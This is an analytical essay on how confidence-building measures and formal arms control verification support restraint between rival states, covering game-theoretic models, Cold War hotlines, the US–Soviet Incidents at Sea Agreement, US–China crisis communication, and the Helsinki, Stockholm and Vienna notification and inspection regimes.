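# Confidence-building measures and formal verification as routes to restraint between rivals

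## Restraint between rivals who doubt each other

Confidence-building measures and formal verification are two ways to make it safer for rival states to hold back from a weapon or technology that both could pursue. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step such as a hotline, a notification or a rule of conduct that makes a rival's behaviour easier to read without capping its forces. For example, two navies might agree how their ships will signal when they meet, or a state might tell its neighbour about a military exercise before it starts. In arms control, formal verification is a set of agreed procedures by which one party or a third party checks whether another is keeping to a binding limit. A treaty or similar agreement must first set that limit. Inspectors then compare what a state has declared with what they find through site visits and satellite images.

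Both routes aim at restraint, which means choosing not to develop, deploy or use something in the expectation that a rival will hold back too. Most of the experience with them comes from the Cold War, and the United States and China now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. The routes overlap in practice. Krepon (1998), in a handbook on confidence-building measures, writes that the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to mandatory on-site inspections in the Stockholm accord of 1986, which was meant to ease worry about large military exercises.

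The idea that enemies might cooperate on military matters took its modern form around 1960. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote the most widely used definition of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints alongside other definitions that have been forgotten. Their definition starts from the observation that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in keeping down the cost and risk of the arms competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes anyway. These aims do not require fewer weapons, and *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper in the journal *Operations Research*, allowed that by some measures the level of armament might not fall at all. The strategist Donald Brennan, who wrote one of the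 forgotten definitions, added the condition that arms control should remove more danger than the control measures themselves introduce. Those measures can introduce danger because one side may hold back while its rival does not.

A state's participation in negotiations is weak evidence of what it wants, since not every state that negotiates wants to cooperate. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article from 2018, finds that governments have sought disarmament, stability and military advantage, often in the same treaty. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength, and Germany and Japan later cheated on their commitments.

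### The security dilemma

States that want only to keep what they have can still end up in an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, and many of the ways one state makes itself safer make others less safe. Jervis calls this second problem the security dilemma. Bars on a house's windows protect the householder without threatening the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open before the First World War could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis judges that they were partly right, since the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

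The dilemma is worse when leaders do not know they are in it. A government that is sure its own arms are defensive, and sure that its rival knows this, will take any objection as proof of hostile intent. In the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. He did not allow for the possibility that the Soviet Union was merely afraid. The opposite mistake can do more harm. British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and followed a policy that Jervis considers well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but which helped to destroy Europe.

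### Doubts about intentions, capabilities and compliance

A state may not know what its rival intends, what the rival can do, or whether the rival is keeping an agreement the two have made. *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (Nelson, 2018) distinguishes capabilities (what states have in their arsenals) from intentions (whether and how they plan to use them), and counts a negotiator's sincerity among the intentions.

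Compliance should be considered separately from goodwill, because a hostile state may keep a promise it has no incentive to break, while a friendly leader may make a promise in good faith but fail to deliver it at home. Because of this second possibility, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, distinguish the belief that a counterpart means no harm from the belief that the counterpart can carry out a commitment.

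Realist scholars, who expect states to look after themselves first, disagree about whether uncertainty about intentions or capabilities matters more. As Nelson summarises them, John Mearsheimer holds that uncertainty about intentions matters more because it makes any given capability threatening. Kenneth Waltz thought intentions were unknowable and could change at any time, so a prudent state watches capabilities. Satellites can count missile silos, but observers have to infer intentions, which a new leader can reverse. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war, lists deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control as sources of doubt. Better sensors help with poor intelligence but do much less to stop states misreading what the sensors detect.

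Either trust or assurance can settle a doubt about whether a rival will hold back. Trust is the belief that the rival would show restraint even if it could cheat undetected. Assurance is a reason to expect compliance that does not depend on the rival's goodwill, such as the likelihood that cheating would be detected. A shopkeeper who leaves an employee alone with an open till is relying on trust. A camera over the till would provide assurance, whether or not the shopkeeper also trusts the employee. Scholars define trust differently. Wheeler and colleagues look for it in a leader's conduct, specifically a willingness to accept vulnerability. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, follow the political scientist Andrew Kydd in treating trust as the probability one state assigns to the other being benign, which makes it easier to use in calculations.

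### Willing and opportunist rivals

Suppose two states must each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. A willing rival prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, and races only out of fear. An opportunist rival has the opposite preference, so it cheats unless it expects to be caught. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each type of rival; higher is better.

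| Outcome for the state | Payoff if it is willing | Payoff if it is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races while the rival holds back | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Two states that are each willing to hold back if the other does are in what game theorists call a Stag Hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Two opportunists are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other does. Each state knows which type it is but has to guess its rival's type.

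Take a willing state, and let p be the chance it gives to the rival's being willing too. Assume for the moment that a willing rival will hold back and an opportunist will race. Holding back then earns 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an expected 3p. Racing earns 2 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p. The state does at least as well by holding back when

3p ≥ 2p + 1 − p,

which reduces to p ≥ ½. At p = 0.4, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the state races. At p = 0.6 the figures are 1.8 and 1.6, and it holds back. Two willing states that each put the chance at 0.4 will both race and collect 1 apiece, when each could have had 3.

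One half is a minimum, because the rival is making the same calculation. A willing rival that doubts the first state will race, so the first state needs to believe both that the rival is willing and that the rival trusts it enough in return. Jervis observes that a hunter in a stag hunt who voices doubts about the others gives them reason to fear that he will desert, which makes them more likely to desert.

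For the opportunist, holding back is again worth 3p, while racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is better by 1 at every value of p, so an opportunist races even when it is certain of its rival's good faith. Only a real chance of being caught could change its choice.

The threshold of one half depends on the particular payoffs, and in real disputes the lowest payoff, for holding back alone, affects it most. Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. If the payoff for holding back alone were 0.5 instead of 0, the willing state would need a p of only one third; if it were −2, it would need three quarters. American officials disagreed about how bad this outcome would be when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its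 advocates thought that letting the Russians build the bomb first made catastrophe "all but certain". The two camps could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about what to do.

### Fear and temptation

A willing state races out of fear. It would rather have the payoff of 3 from mutual restraint, but gives it up to avoid the 0 it would get by holding back alone. Anything that makes it trust the rival more, or reduces the harm of being wrong, can therefore change its conduct. An opportunist races because it wants the 4 it would get if only the rival held back. Better understanding between the two governments does not remove that temptation, because the opportunist has no mistaken belief to correct.

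In *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues (2005) point out that a player who defects because he fears exploitation makes the same move as one who defects from greed, and that his partner will read it as proof of bad character. They cite a 1977 review of more than a thousand Prisoner's Dilemma studies, which concluded that lack of trust was a greater obstacle to cooperation than greed. This is some reason to look for fear before greed, but it is thin evidence about states, because laboratory players have little to lose and governments choose negotiators for qualities other than those of the average volunteer.

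A willing state ought to be able to overcome a rival's fear if it can do something that an opportunist would not. Kydd's model, which Yoder and Haynes set out and then tested, has two rounds, the first for lower stakes. If the first-round stakes are too low, an opportunist will cooperate at first so that it can cheat in the second round. If they are too high, even a willing state will not risk cooperating. In a band between these levels, only willing states cooperate, so each state learns what the other is. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use and a p of 0.2, the band runs from 0.4 to about 0.67 of the full stakes. Kydd concluded that security seekers can find such a step however mistrustful they are at the start.

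That result depends on how much an opportunist can gain by fooling its rival. In the table above, an opportunist that fools a willing rival in the second round gains 3 (a 4 instead of a 1), while a willing state that proves itself gains only 2. With those numbers the band shrinks, and when p is below one sixth, no first step cleanly separates willing states from opportunists.

When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, middling stakes worked best, as the model predicts. But cooperation was much rarer than predicted, even between two benign players, and low initial trust made it rarer still. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, names several obstacles that governments face but the experiment left out. A rising power that behaves well while others can still constrain it has shown little about how it will behave later. The gestures that reassure a rival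 often leave the sender more exposed, so even honest states hesitate to make them. And a rival may cooperate on one issue for reasons unrelated to the issue its counterpart cares about.

When a rival is tempted to cheat, the remedy is to change the payoffs or the odds of getting away with it. Jervis notes that if a Prisoner's Dilemma repeats indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice, and that breaking one large bargain into many small ones lets each side see whether the other has kept its part before it risks more. Both remedies require each side to see what the other does, because an opportunist that cheats in secret loses nothing in the next round. Verification is supposed to make cheating visible, and Wheeler and colleagues add that it must detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond.

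Jervis recommended inspection for the case of fear, in which each side will cooperate if it expects the other to. It may therefore be too simple to prescribe talk for fearful rivals and inspection for tempted ones. An opportunist can install a hotline as readily as a willing state can, and a willing state may be too frightened to let inspectors in. Can confidence-building measures raise p when both kinds of rival can adopt them, and can verification restrain an opportunist without first requiring trust the rivals lack?

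## Hotlines and rules for encounters at sea

Governments use hotlines and rules of conduct at sea to keep an accident or a misread manoeuvre from starting a war. Hotlines let rivals talk to each other, and the rules guide how their forces behave, while some other confidence-building measures supply facts in advance.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin first proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders in 1958, as Simon and Simon (2017) recount in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. The United States made a formal proposal in April 1962, and the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty in June. The talks then stalled until the Cuban missile crisis that October showed how badly the two leaders needed a fast channel. Their representatives signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Kennedy,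 in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, presented it as a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

The so-called "red telephone" was a teletype, a machine that sends and prints typed messages. American officials first considered a telephone, but an outburst, a clumsy phrase or a mistranslation in a live call between two frightened leaders could have made things worse. Text gave each leader time to think before answering. The historian Bernd Greiner adds in DW's *Ukraine war* that outsiders could tap a telephone but not the teletype.

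The two governments set out the working details in an annex to their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the receiver, so the Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of Russian-language terminals and received four English-language sets in return. Each side also prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and handed them to the other's embassy. The main cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to an Aerospace Corporation summary (2021), and a radio circuit through Tangier was the backup.

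Glenn Nordin, an army translator, worked on the American end of the hotline from 1963 to 1966 and later described the routine in *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* (Vergun, 2013). Each team had an officer translator, an enlisted translator and a teletype operator. They worked in the basement of the Pentagon and tested the line every hour. Nordin sent passages from an American geography schoolbook, which tested the equipment without offending the Soviets. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable with his plough.

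The memorandum required each government to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver any message promptly to its leader, but it did not require either government to reply.

### The hotline in the Six-Day War

The American and Soviet leaders first used the link in earnest on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. By 10 June President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Aleksey Kosygin had exchanged 20 messages, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The exchange on 8 June came closest to the link's intended use. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and Kosygin first learned of it from Johnson's message. He passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

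On 6 June Johnson used the hotline to complain that the Soviet press was accusing the United States of joining the war. He told Kosygin to check his facts, since "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials asked their ships' crews in the Mediterranean, who confirmed the American account, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. The message worked because Kosygin did not have to take Johnson's word for it. However, he never told Johnson the result, and American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow no longer believed.

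Soviet leaders also used the link in ways that did little to calm the crisis. They sent nothing over it in the three weeks before the war, as tension rose. Simon and Simon suspect that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had drafted the first message in advance to buy time for the Arab armies. The message lacked urgency and mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon allow that Moscow may not yet have known this. On 10 June Kosygin threatened "military" action if Israel did not stop. The Americans made no counter-threat and told him that Israel was about to cease fire, and the crisis passed after six messages in a little over three hours. Simon and Simon credit the level-headed American reaction.

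The link was also poorly suited to bargaining. The two countries' ambassadors negotiated the ceasefire at the United Nations in New York, and the Soviet ambassador could not get instructions as fast as the leaders could write to each other. When he asked Moscow for guidance on the first night, the Politburo had already gone to bed. Leaders who answer each other within minutes also have to do without information from slower channels. On 10 June a KGB officer had orders to sound out an American official about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but the two met for lunch too late to affect the outcome.

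According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials had wanted to reserve the link for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. But when Johnson proposed yearly summits after the war, Kosygin declined, saying Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

In 1967 Johnson and Kosygin both wanted to hear from each other, and both replied. American officials have had less success with China. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The American plane made an emergency landing, and China held its crew for eleven days. According to a Dr Green in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, President George W. Bush tried twelve times to reach his counterpart, Jiang Zemin, and failed.

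The United States and China agreed to set up a military hotline in 2008. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) describes it as a procedure for arranging calls. One capital requests a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, though the officials can also talk immediately. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea in March 2009, the Americans tried the hotline, but "it just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy. Officials from the two sides spoke about 24 hours later.

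In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. A US official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows 'Concerning Lack of Interest' in Talks, DOD Says* said the call was meant to keep Beijing from misunderstanding what the United States had done. Wei declined, and China's defence ministry explained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange. Beijing therefore openly refused the call, though it is often described as unanswered.

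David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline with China for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. But when an American raised anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then "Nothing would happen." One explanation is that China's political leaders decide slowly and by consultation, and do not let a general speak for the country in real time. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, offered a less charitable explanation, accusing Beijing of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure.

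Chinese leaders suspect that Americans want a hotline so that they can escape the consequences of a provocation. On this view, answering makes provocation less risky, because an American commander who knows that a call can defuse a collision has less reason to keep reconnaissance flights away from the Chinese coast. If he expects no answer, he must allow for the chance that the next collision will escalate, so refusing to talk puts pressure on the Americans, especially in a crisis, when they most want an answer.

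The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the bureaucracy is slow, earlier contact between political leaders might help, and the Biden administration did try to build such channels. But a government that uses silence as a tactic can do so on any line, including one for AI incidents. Chen (2023) concludes in *A Crisis in Communication* that the two countries need a foundation of trust before the problem can be solved for good. If so, rivals with little trust, who most need a hotline, will be least able to depend on it.

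Most of this testimony comes from American officials, and none of it is later than 2023. In May 2021, Pentagon officials complained that three attempts to reach China's top military officer had gone unanswered. The state-run Global Times replied that China had already offered the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, a conversation with its defence minister. The two accounts, both reported in the San Juan Daily Star, suggest that the dispute was partly over who should talk to whom.

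### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet crews in the 1960s regularly bumped each other's ships, flew low over them, aimed weapons in mock attacks and shone searchlights at each other's bridges. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had been making close passes at the aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the agreement the two navies made to prevent such incidents. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

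Article II requires captains to follow the letter and spirit of the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions. Article III adds rules for warships that meet. Ships must remain "well clear" of each other, but the article doesn't specify a distance. Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed stand-off distance, and the Americans refused. A ship may watch the other fleet, but it must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not manoeuvre in a way that embarrasses or endangers the ship it is watching. Ships near a formation must not hinder its movements, and formations must not manoeuvre in busy traffic lanes. Ships must also keep clear of vessels launching aircraft or taking on supplies, because these cannot easily change course.

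Ships in sight of each other must use the standard international codes to signal what they are doing. A ship exercising with a submerged submarine must also signal the submarine's presence to warn the other side. Captains may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge. Article IV also forbids pilots to simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

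The ban on simulated attacks does the most to make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret. Suppose that of every hundred aircraft flying an attack run at a ship, ninety-nine are pretending. Each run then has a one per cent chance of being real, and a real attacker can pass for a mock one. If the ban stops ninety of the mock runs, one in ten of the remaining runs is real. The ship's captain faces far fewer scares but has more reason to fear each one, so a navy that bans mock attacks still needs a way to deal with violations.

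The Federation of American Scientists summarises the agreement's procedures. The parties give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything they plan to do at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft. When an incident occurs, they pass the details through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Their naval officers meet once a year to review how the agreement has worked. At the first review, in 1973, they added a protocol banning mock attacks on the other side's civilian ships.

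Leaving this work to sailors seems to have mattered. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, concludes that the navy-to-navy channel did more than conventional diplomacy to change how the two fleets behaved. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side in 1973, told the delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to admit that the Russians could be right. One American delegate thought Soviet officers valued the arrangement because dealing directly with the US Navy set them apart from the other Soviet services.

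### How far incidents fell

Pedrozo writes that the number of incidents fell from one hundred to forty a year within two years of the agreement. For these figures, Pedrozo cites a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, but no Navy records. Pedrozo also does not explain who counted the incidents, what qualified as one, or how often the fleets met in each period. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, agrees that incidents dropped substantially in the first decade but gives no numbers. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

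There is good reason to believe that incidents fell, but little evidence that they fell by exactly sixty per cent. The witnesses are mostly American and have ties to the Navy, and relations between the two countries were improving when the agreement took effect, which might have calmed the crews anyway. The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 is better evidence in one respect, because the crews had opportunity and motive to misbehave. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them.

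### Why the design did less for the United States and China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up a forum for discussing safety at sea. They used the forum after the EP-3 collision, holding a special meeting in Guam in September 2001 and a working group meeting in Beijing that December. Washington still maintained that its ships and aircraft had been acting lawfully, while Beijing insisted that their presence threatened Chinese security.

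In 2014 the United States and China added rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, which on paper gave them much of what the Americans and Soviets had agreed in 1972. They also agreed to assess incidents each year under the 1998 forum. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls these understandings ambiguous and voluntary. It proposes a binding agreement, but says rules will not prevent incidents without a political compromise.

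The compromise would have to cover where American forces may go. Each coastal state has an exclusive economic zone, a band of sea reaching up to 200 nautical miles from shore in which it controls fishing and other resources. The United States holds that foreign navies may operate and gather intelligence there without permission, while China regards such surveillance as a hostile act that it may restrict. A rule requiring surveillance ships to keep a safe distance assumes that they have a right to be there, which China disputes.

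The Soviet Union had a navy that operated around the world, and it mostly shared the American interest in open seas. Where it did not, the 1972 agreement failed too. Its rules of manoeuvre had not settled who could sail through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as territorial sea. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through those waters to challenge the Soviet demand that foreign warships ask permission, and two Soviet frigates deliberately rammed the American ships. The governments settled the matter in 1989 with a joint statement that warships may pass innocently through territorial waters without notice or permission.

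China could also use civilian ships to get around any agreement between navies. In March 2009 a Chinese navy intelligence ship and patrol vessels from two civilian agencies confronted the USNS Impeccable, a surveillance ship, but two cargo ships carried out the most dangerous manoeuvres, trying to snag its towed cable and then stopping in its path. In May fishing boats came within ninety feet of the USNS Victorious. Pedrozo argues that American video shows the civilian crews acting for the Chinese government. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered them. The 1973 US–Soviet protocol would not have helped either, because it protected civilian ships from mock attacks but did not restrict what their crews did. An opportunist government could therefore sign such an agreement and use fishing boats instead of warships to harass the other side.

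Pedrozo, a former Navy lawyer, argued against a new agreement with China. One objection, that an agreement would flatter a Chinese navy with no aircraft carriers, is out of date because China has since commissioned several. The objections about the legal dispute and the use of civilian ships are harder to dismiss. Pedrozo also reports that Chinese pilots intercepted American aircraft much more safely after 2001, before the two countries had agreed any rules of behaviour, so conduct can evidently improve without such rules.

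### Whether better relations come first

Marie-France Desjardins argues in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* that enthusiasts have oversold these measures. Desjardins thinks they take the same painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security relations and can fail just as easily, but achieve much less. Desjardins also thinks advocates underrate the obstacles to a meaningful agreement.

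This criticism raises doubt about whether the agreements improve relations. If the obstacles between hostile states are so high, most agreements will come after relations have begun to improve, and observers may then credit the agreements with the improvement. Loose definitions make this error easier, because if every friendly gesture counts as a confidence-building measure, friendly states will always appear to have more of them. The Stimson Center's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998) notes that Desjardins criticised specialists for relabelling too many state initiatives in this way.

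The origins of the 1972 agreement fit the sceptical view quite well, because the danger at sea was not enough to persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, when the incidents were already dangerous, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. In between, the new Nixon administration pressed for ratification of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute describes this as a sign to Moscow that Nixon was serious about better relations. Talks opened in October 1971, and Nixon's planned visit to Moscow gave them urgency.

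The agreement held when relations worsened, which suggests that it did not merely reflect good relations. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, persuaded officials not to postpone it. Cifrino warned that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach, and pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations like these. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

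Three more reviews between 1981 and 1983 were cordial. Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped", and that after Soviet complaints the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreed channel, and its Pacific commander said the harassment ended. At the 1984 review, an American admiral found the Soviets anxious to save the agreement.

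These episodes are the best evidence against the sceptics. The two governments needed better relations to make the agreement, but their navies kept using it when relations were poor, and specific complaints led to changes in conduct. American officers supply nearly all the testimony, and both navies had their own reasons to avoid collisions, so the agreement cannot be credited with every safe encounter. Still, it gave them a way to raise complaints when other military contacts had lapsed. The American and Russian navies were still holding the review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

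Krepon makes a larger claim, that confidence-building measures played an essential part in improving East–West relations. The naval record does not support that much. Relations worsened into the early 1980s while the reviews went on, and good conduct at sea gave each government little reason to revise its view of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a state puts the chance that its rival is willing at 0.4. It expects a willing rival to obey the rules at sea 95 per cent of the time and an opportunist 90 per cent, since neither wants to lose a ship by accident. If the rival obeys, the chance that it is willing becomes

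(0.4 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90) ≈ 0.41.

In the game set out earlier, a willing state needed at least 0.5 before it would hold back, so this state would still race. The rules would have made an accidental war less likely without making the state much more confident about its rival's intentions. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) similarly finds little sign that the Cold War measures for military exercises on land gave the participants confidence in one another's benign intent.

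## Exchanging military data and giving notice

On land, governments worried more about an army assembling for an exercise and then attacking than about units colliding. Warsaw Pact forces exercised in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 and invaded it that August. From across a border, an exercise and the start of an invasion can look alike until quite late. Declarations and advance notice set a baseline for comparison. If every state lists its units and their bases and announces its large exercises weeks ahead, a division that leaves barracks unannounced stands out.

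Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of large troop concentrations are the start of an attack, that peaceful states announce 98 per cent of their exercises, and that attackers announce half of their concentrations as cover. An announced concentration then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being an attack, and an unannounced one about 20 per cent. Notice reassures only a little, since the risk was 1 per cent to begin with, but its absence is a serious warning. The warning is this strong only because peaceful states almost always give notice. If they announced only 70 per cent of their exercises, an unannounced concentration would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being an attack.

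### Helsinki and Stockholm

Thirty-five states from both Cold War blocs and outside them adopted *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. They said they would announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, giving the purpose, forces, area and expected dates. The Soviet Union's commitment covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. The host could choose whether to invite foreign observers, how many to invite and what they could do.

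Under the text, states give notice on "a voluntary basis", which both superpowers preferred, according to a cable that the U.S. Department of State (2014) has since declassified. During the talks, a proposal for 60 days' notice met a counter-offer of five. The rules also left a large gap. States could decide for themselves whether to announce troop movements that were not manoeuvres, so a government could send an army to a border without notice by calling it a redeployment.

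Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel and former military adviser at Germany's mission in Vienna, reviews the results in an article for the conference's successor, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Between 1975 and 1986, states announced 72 large manoeuvres, and observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions. States also announced 53 smaller exercises, and observers attended 19. Richter calls this limited and selective. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of announcing Zapad-81, a huge exercise held during the Polish crisis of 1981, without giving the promised details.

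The same 35 states agreed much stricter rules in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). They doubled the notice period to 42 days and halved the troop threshold. They also extended the rules to redeployments by requiring notice whenever forces that met the threshold gathered in one place. By 15 November each year, every state had to send the others a calendar of the next year's notifiable exercises.

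| Rule | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of notice | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| Troops that require notice | More than 25,000 | 13,000 | 9,000 |
| Tanks that require notice | No threshold | 300 | 250 |
| Troops that require an invitation to observers | Host's choice | 17,000 | 13,000 |
| Inspections a state must accept each year | None | 3 | 3 |

Lower thresholds apply to parachute drops and landings from the sea, which an attacker can use at short notice. Exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops are exempt from the 42 days' notice, since notifying the neighbours would also alert the troops. The host has to announce these "snap" exercises when they start, and under the Stockholm rules it had to invite observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours.

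### Where notice becomes verification

Besides agreeing to share information, the states at Stockholm promised not to hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the annual calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had announced it by 15 November two years before. Any state that doubted another's compliance could also demand an inspection.

The state receiving the demand had to agree within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36. It could dispute the reasons for the demand, but this could not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to search the area by land, by air or both, though the host could keep them out of sensitive installations.

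The Stockholm document was a confidence-building measure that resembled formal verification. It set a limit, required declarations that could be checked against the facts, and gave inspectors a right of entry. But it limited only exercises that states had failed to announce early enough, and left states free to keep as many troops and tanks as they liked. The commitment was political and not legally binding.

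The inspections were also too few to guard against a surprise attack. Three visits of 48 hours come to six days a year, and each covered a single area. A state would need satellites or other intelligence to decide where to send inspectors. Lundin argues that these inspections, the first mandatory ones the Soviet Union had accepted, mattered mainly as a breakthrough in principle that gave states some confidence the others meant to comply. Military establishments in several countries, not just the Soviet Union, had resisted them. If inspection would hurt a military with something to hide, accepting it is better evidence of intent than sending other states a calendar of planned military activities.

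The first observation visits under the new rules took place in 1987. Richter reports that they confirmed compliance and that contacts between officers helped build trust. But Richter also thinks the measures could improve only after a general understanding about détente. Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the new confidence came from the inspections.

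### The Vienna Document

In 1990 the participating states agreed to exchange data on their forces every year, and combined this with the Stockholm rules in the Vienna Document. They have revised it several times, most recently in 2011. Each December, every state reports the structure, location, manpower and major weapons of its forces for the coming year. The others may visit units to check the report. Under the document, a state worried by another's unusual military activity can also demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, and then call a meeting.

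A state must accept at least one of these evaluation visits a year for every 60 units it reports. If a state reports 60 units and falsifies its entries for ten of them, visitors who choose one unit at random have a one-in-six chance of finding a false entry that year. Good intelligence can improve those odds, but the visitors can go only to units on the list, so they are unlikely to discover a unit that the state leaves off.

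An OSCE article from 2010 explains how the end of the Cold War weakened the system. Armies shrank and split up, so states had fewer units to visit and their exercises rarely reached the thresholds. States rushed to use the inspection quota early each year, leaving no inspections for the remaining months. The forces that assembled before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were too small for the rules to require observers.

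Large states could also deliberately keep their exercises below the thresholds. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, NATO members complained that Russia often broke big exercises into smaller components and classed some of them as snap exercises. By making unannounced activity ordinary, Russia could weaken the baseline without hiding any troops, which is why missing notice is uninformative in the invented example above.

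### The build-up around Ukraine

Ukraine used the procedure for unusual military activity in 2014, when Russia was massing troops near the Ukrainian border, but got no detailed answer. By October 2014, foreign states had carried out 19 verification actions in Ukraine and five in Russia, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Russia had already seized Crimea, and OSCE personnel who tried to enter the peninsula were turned back.

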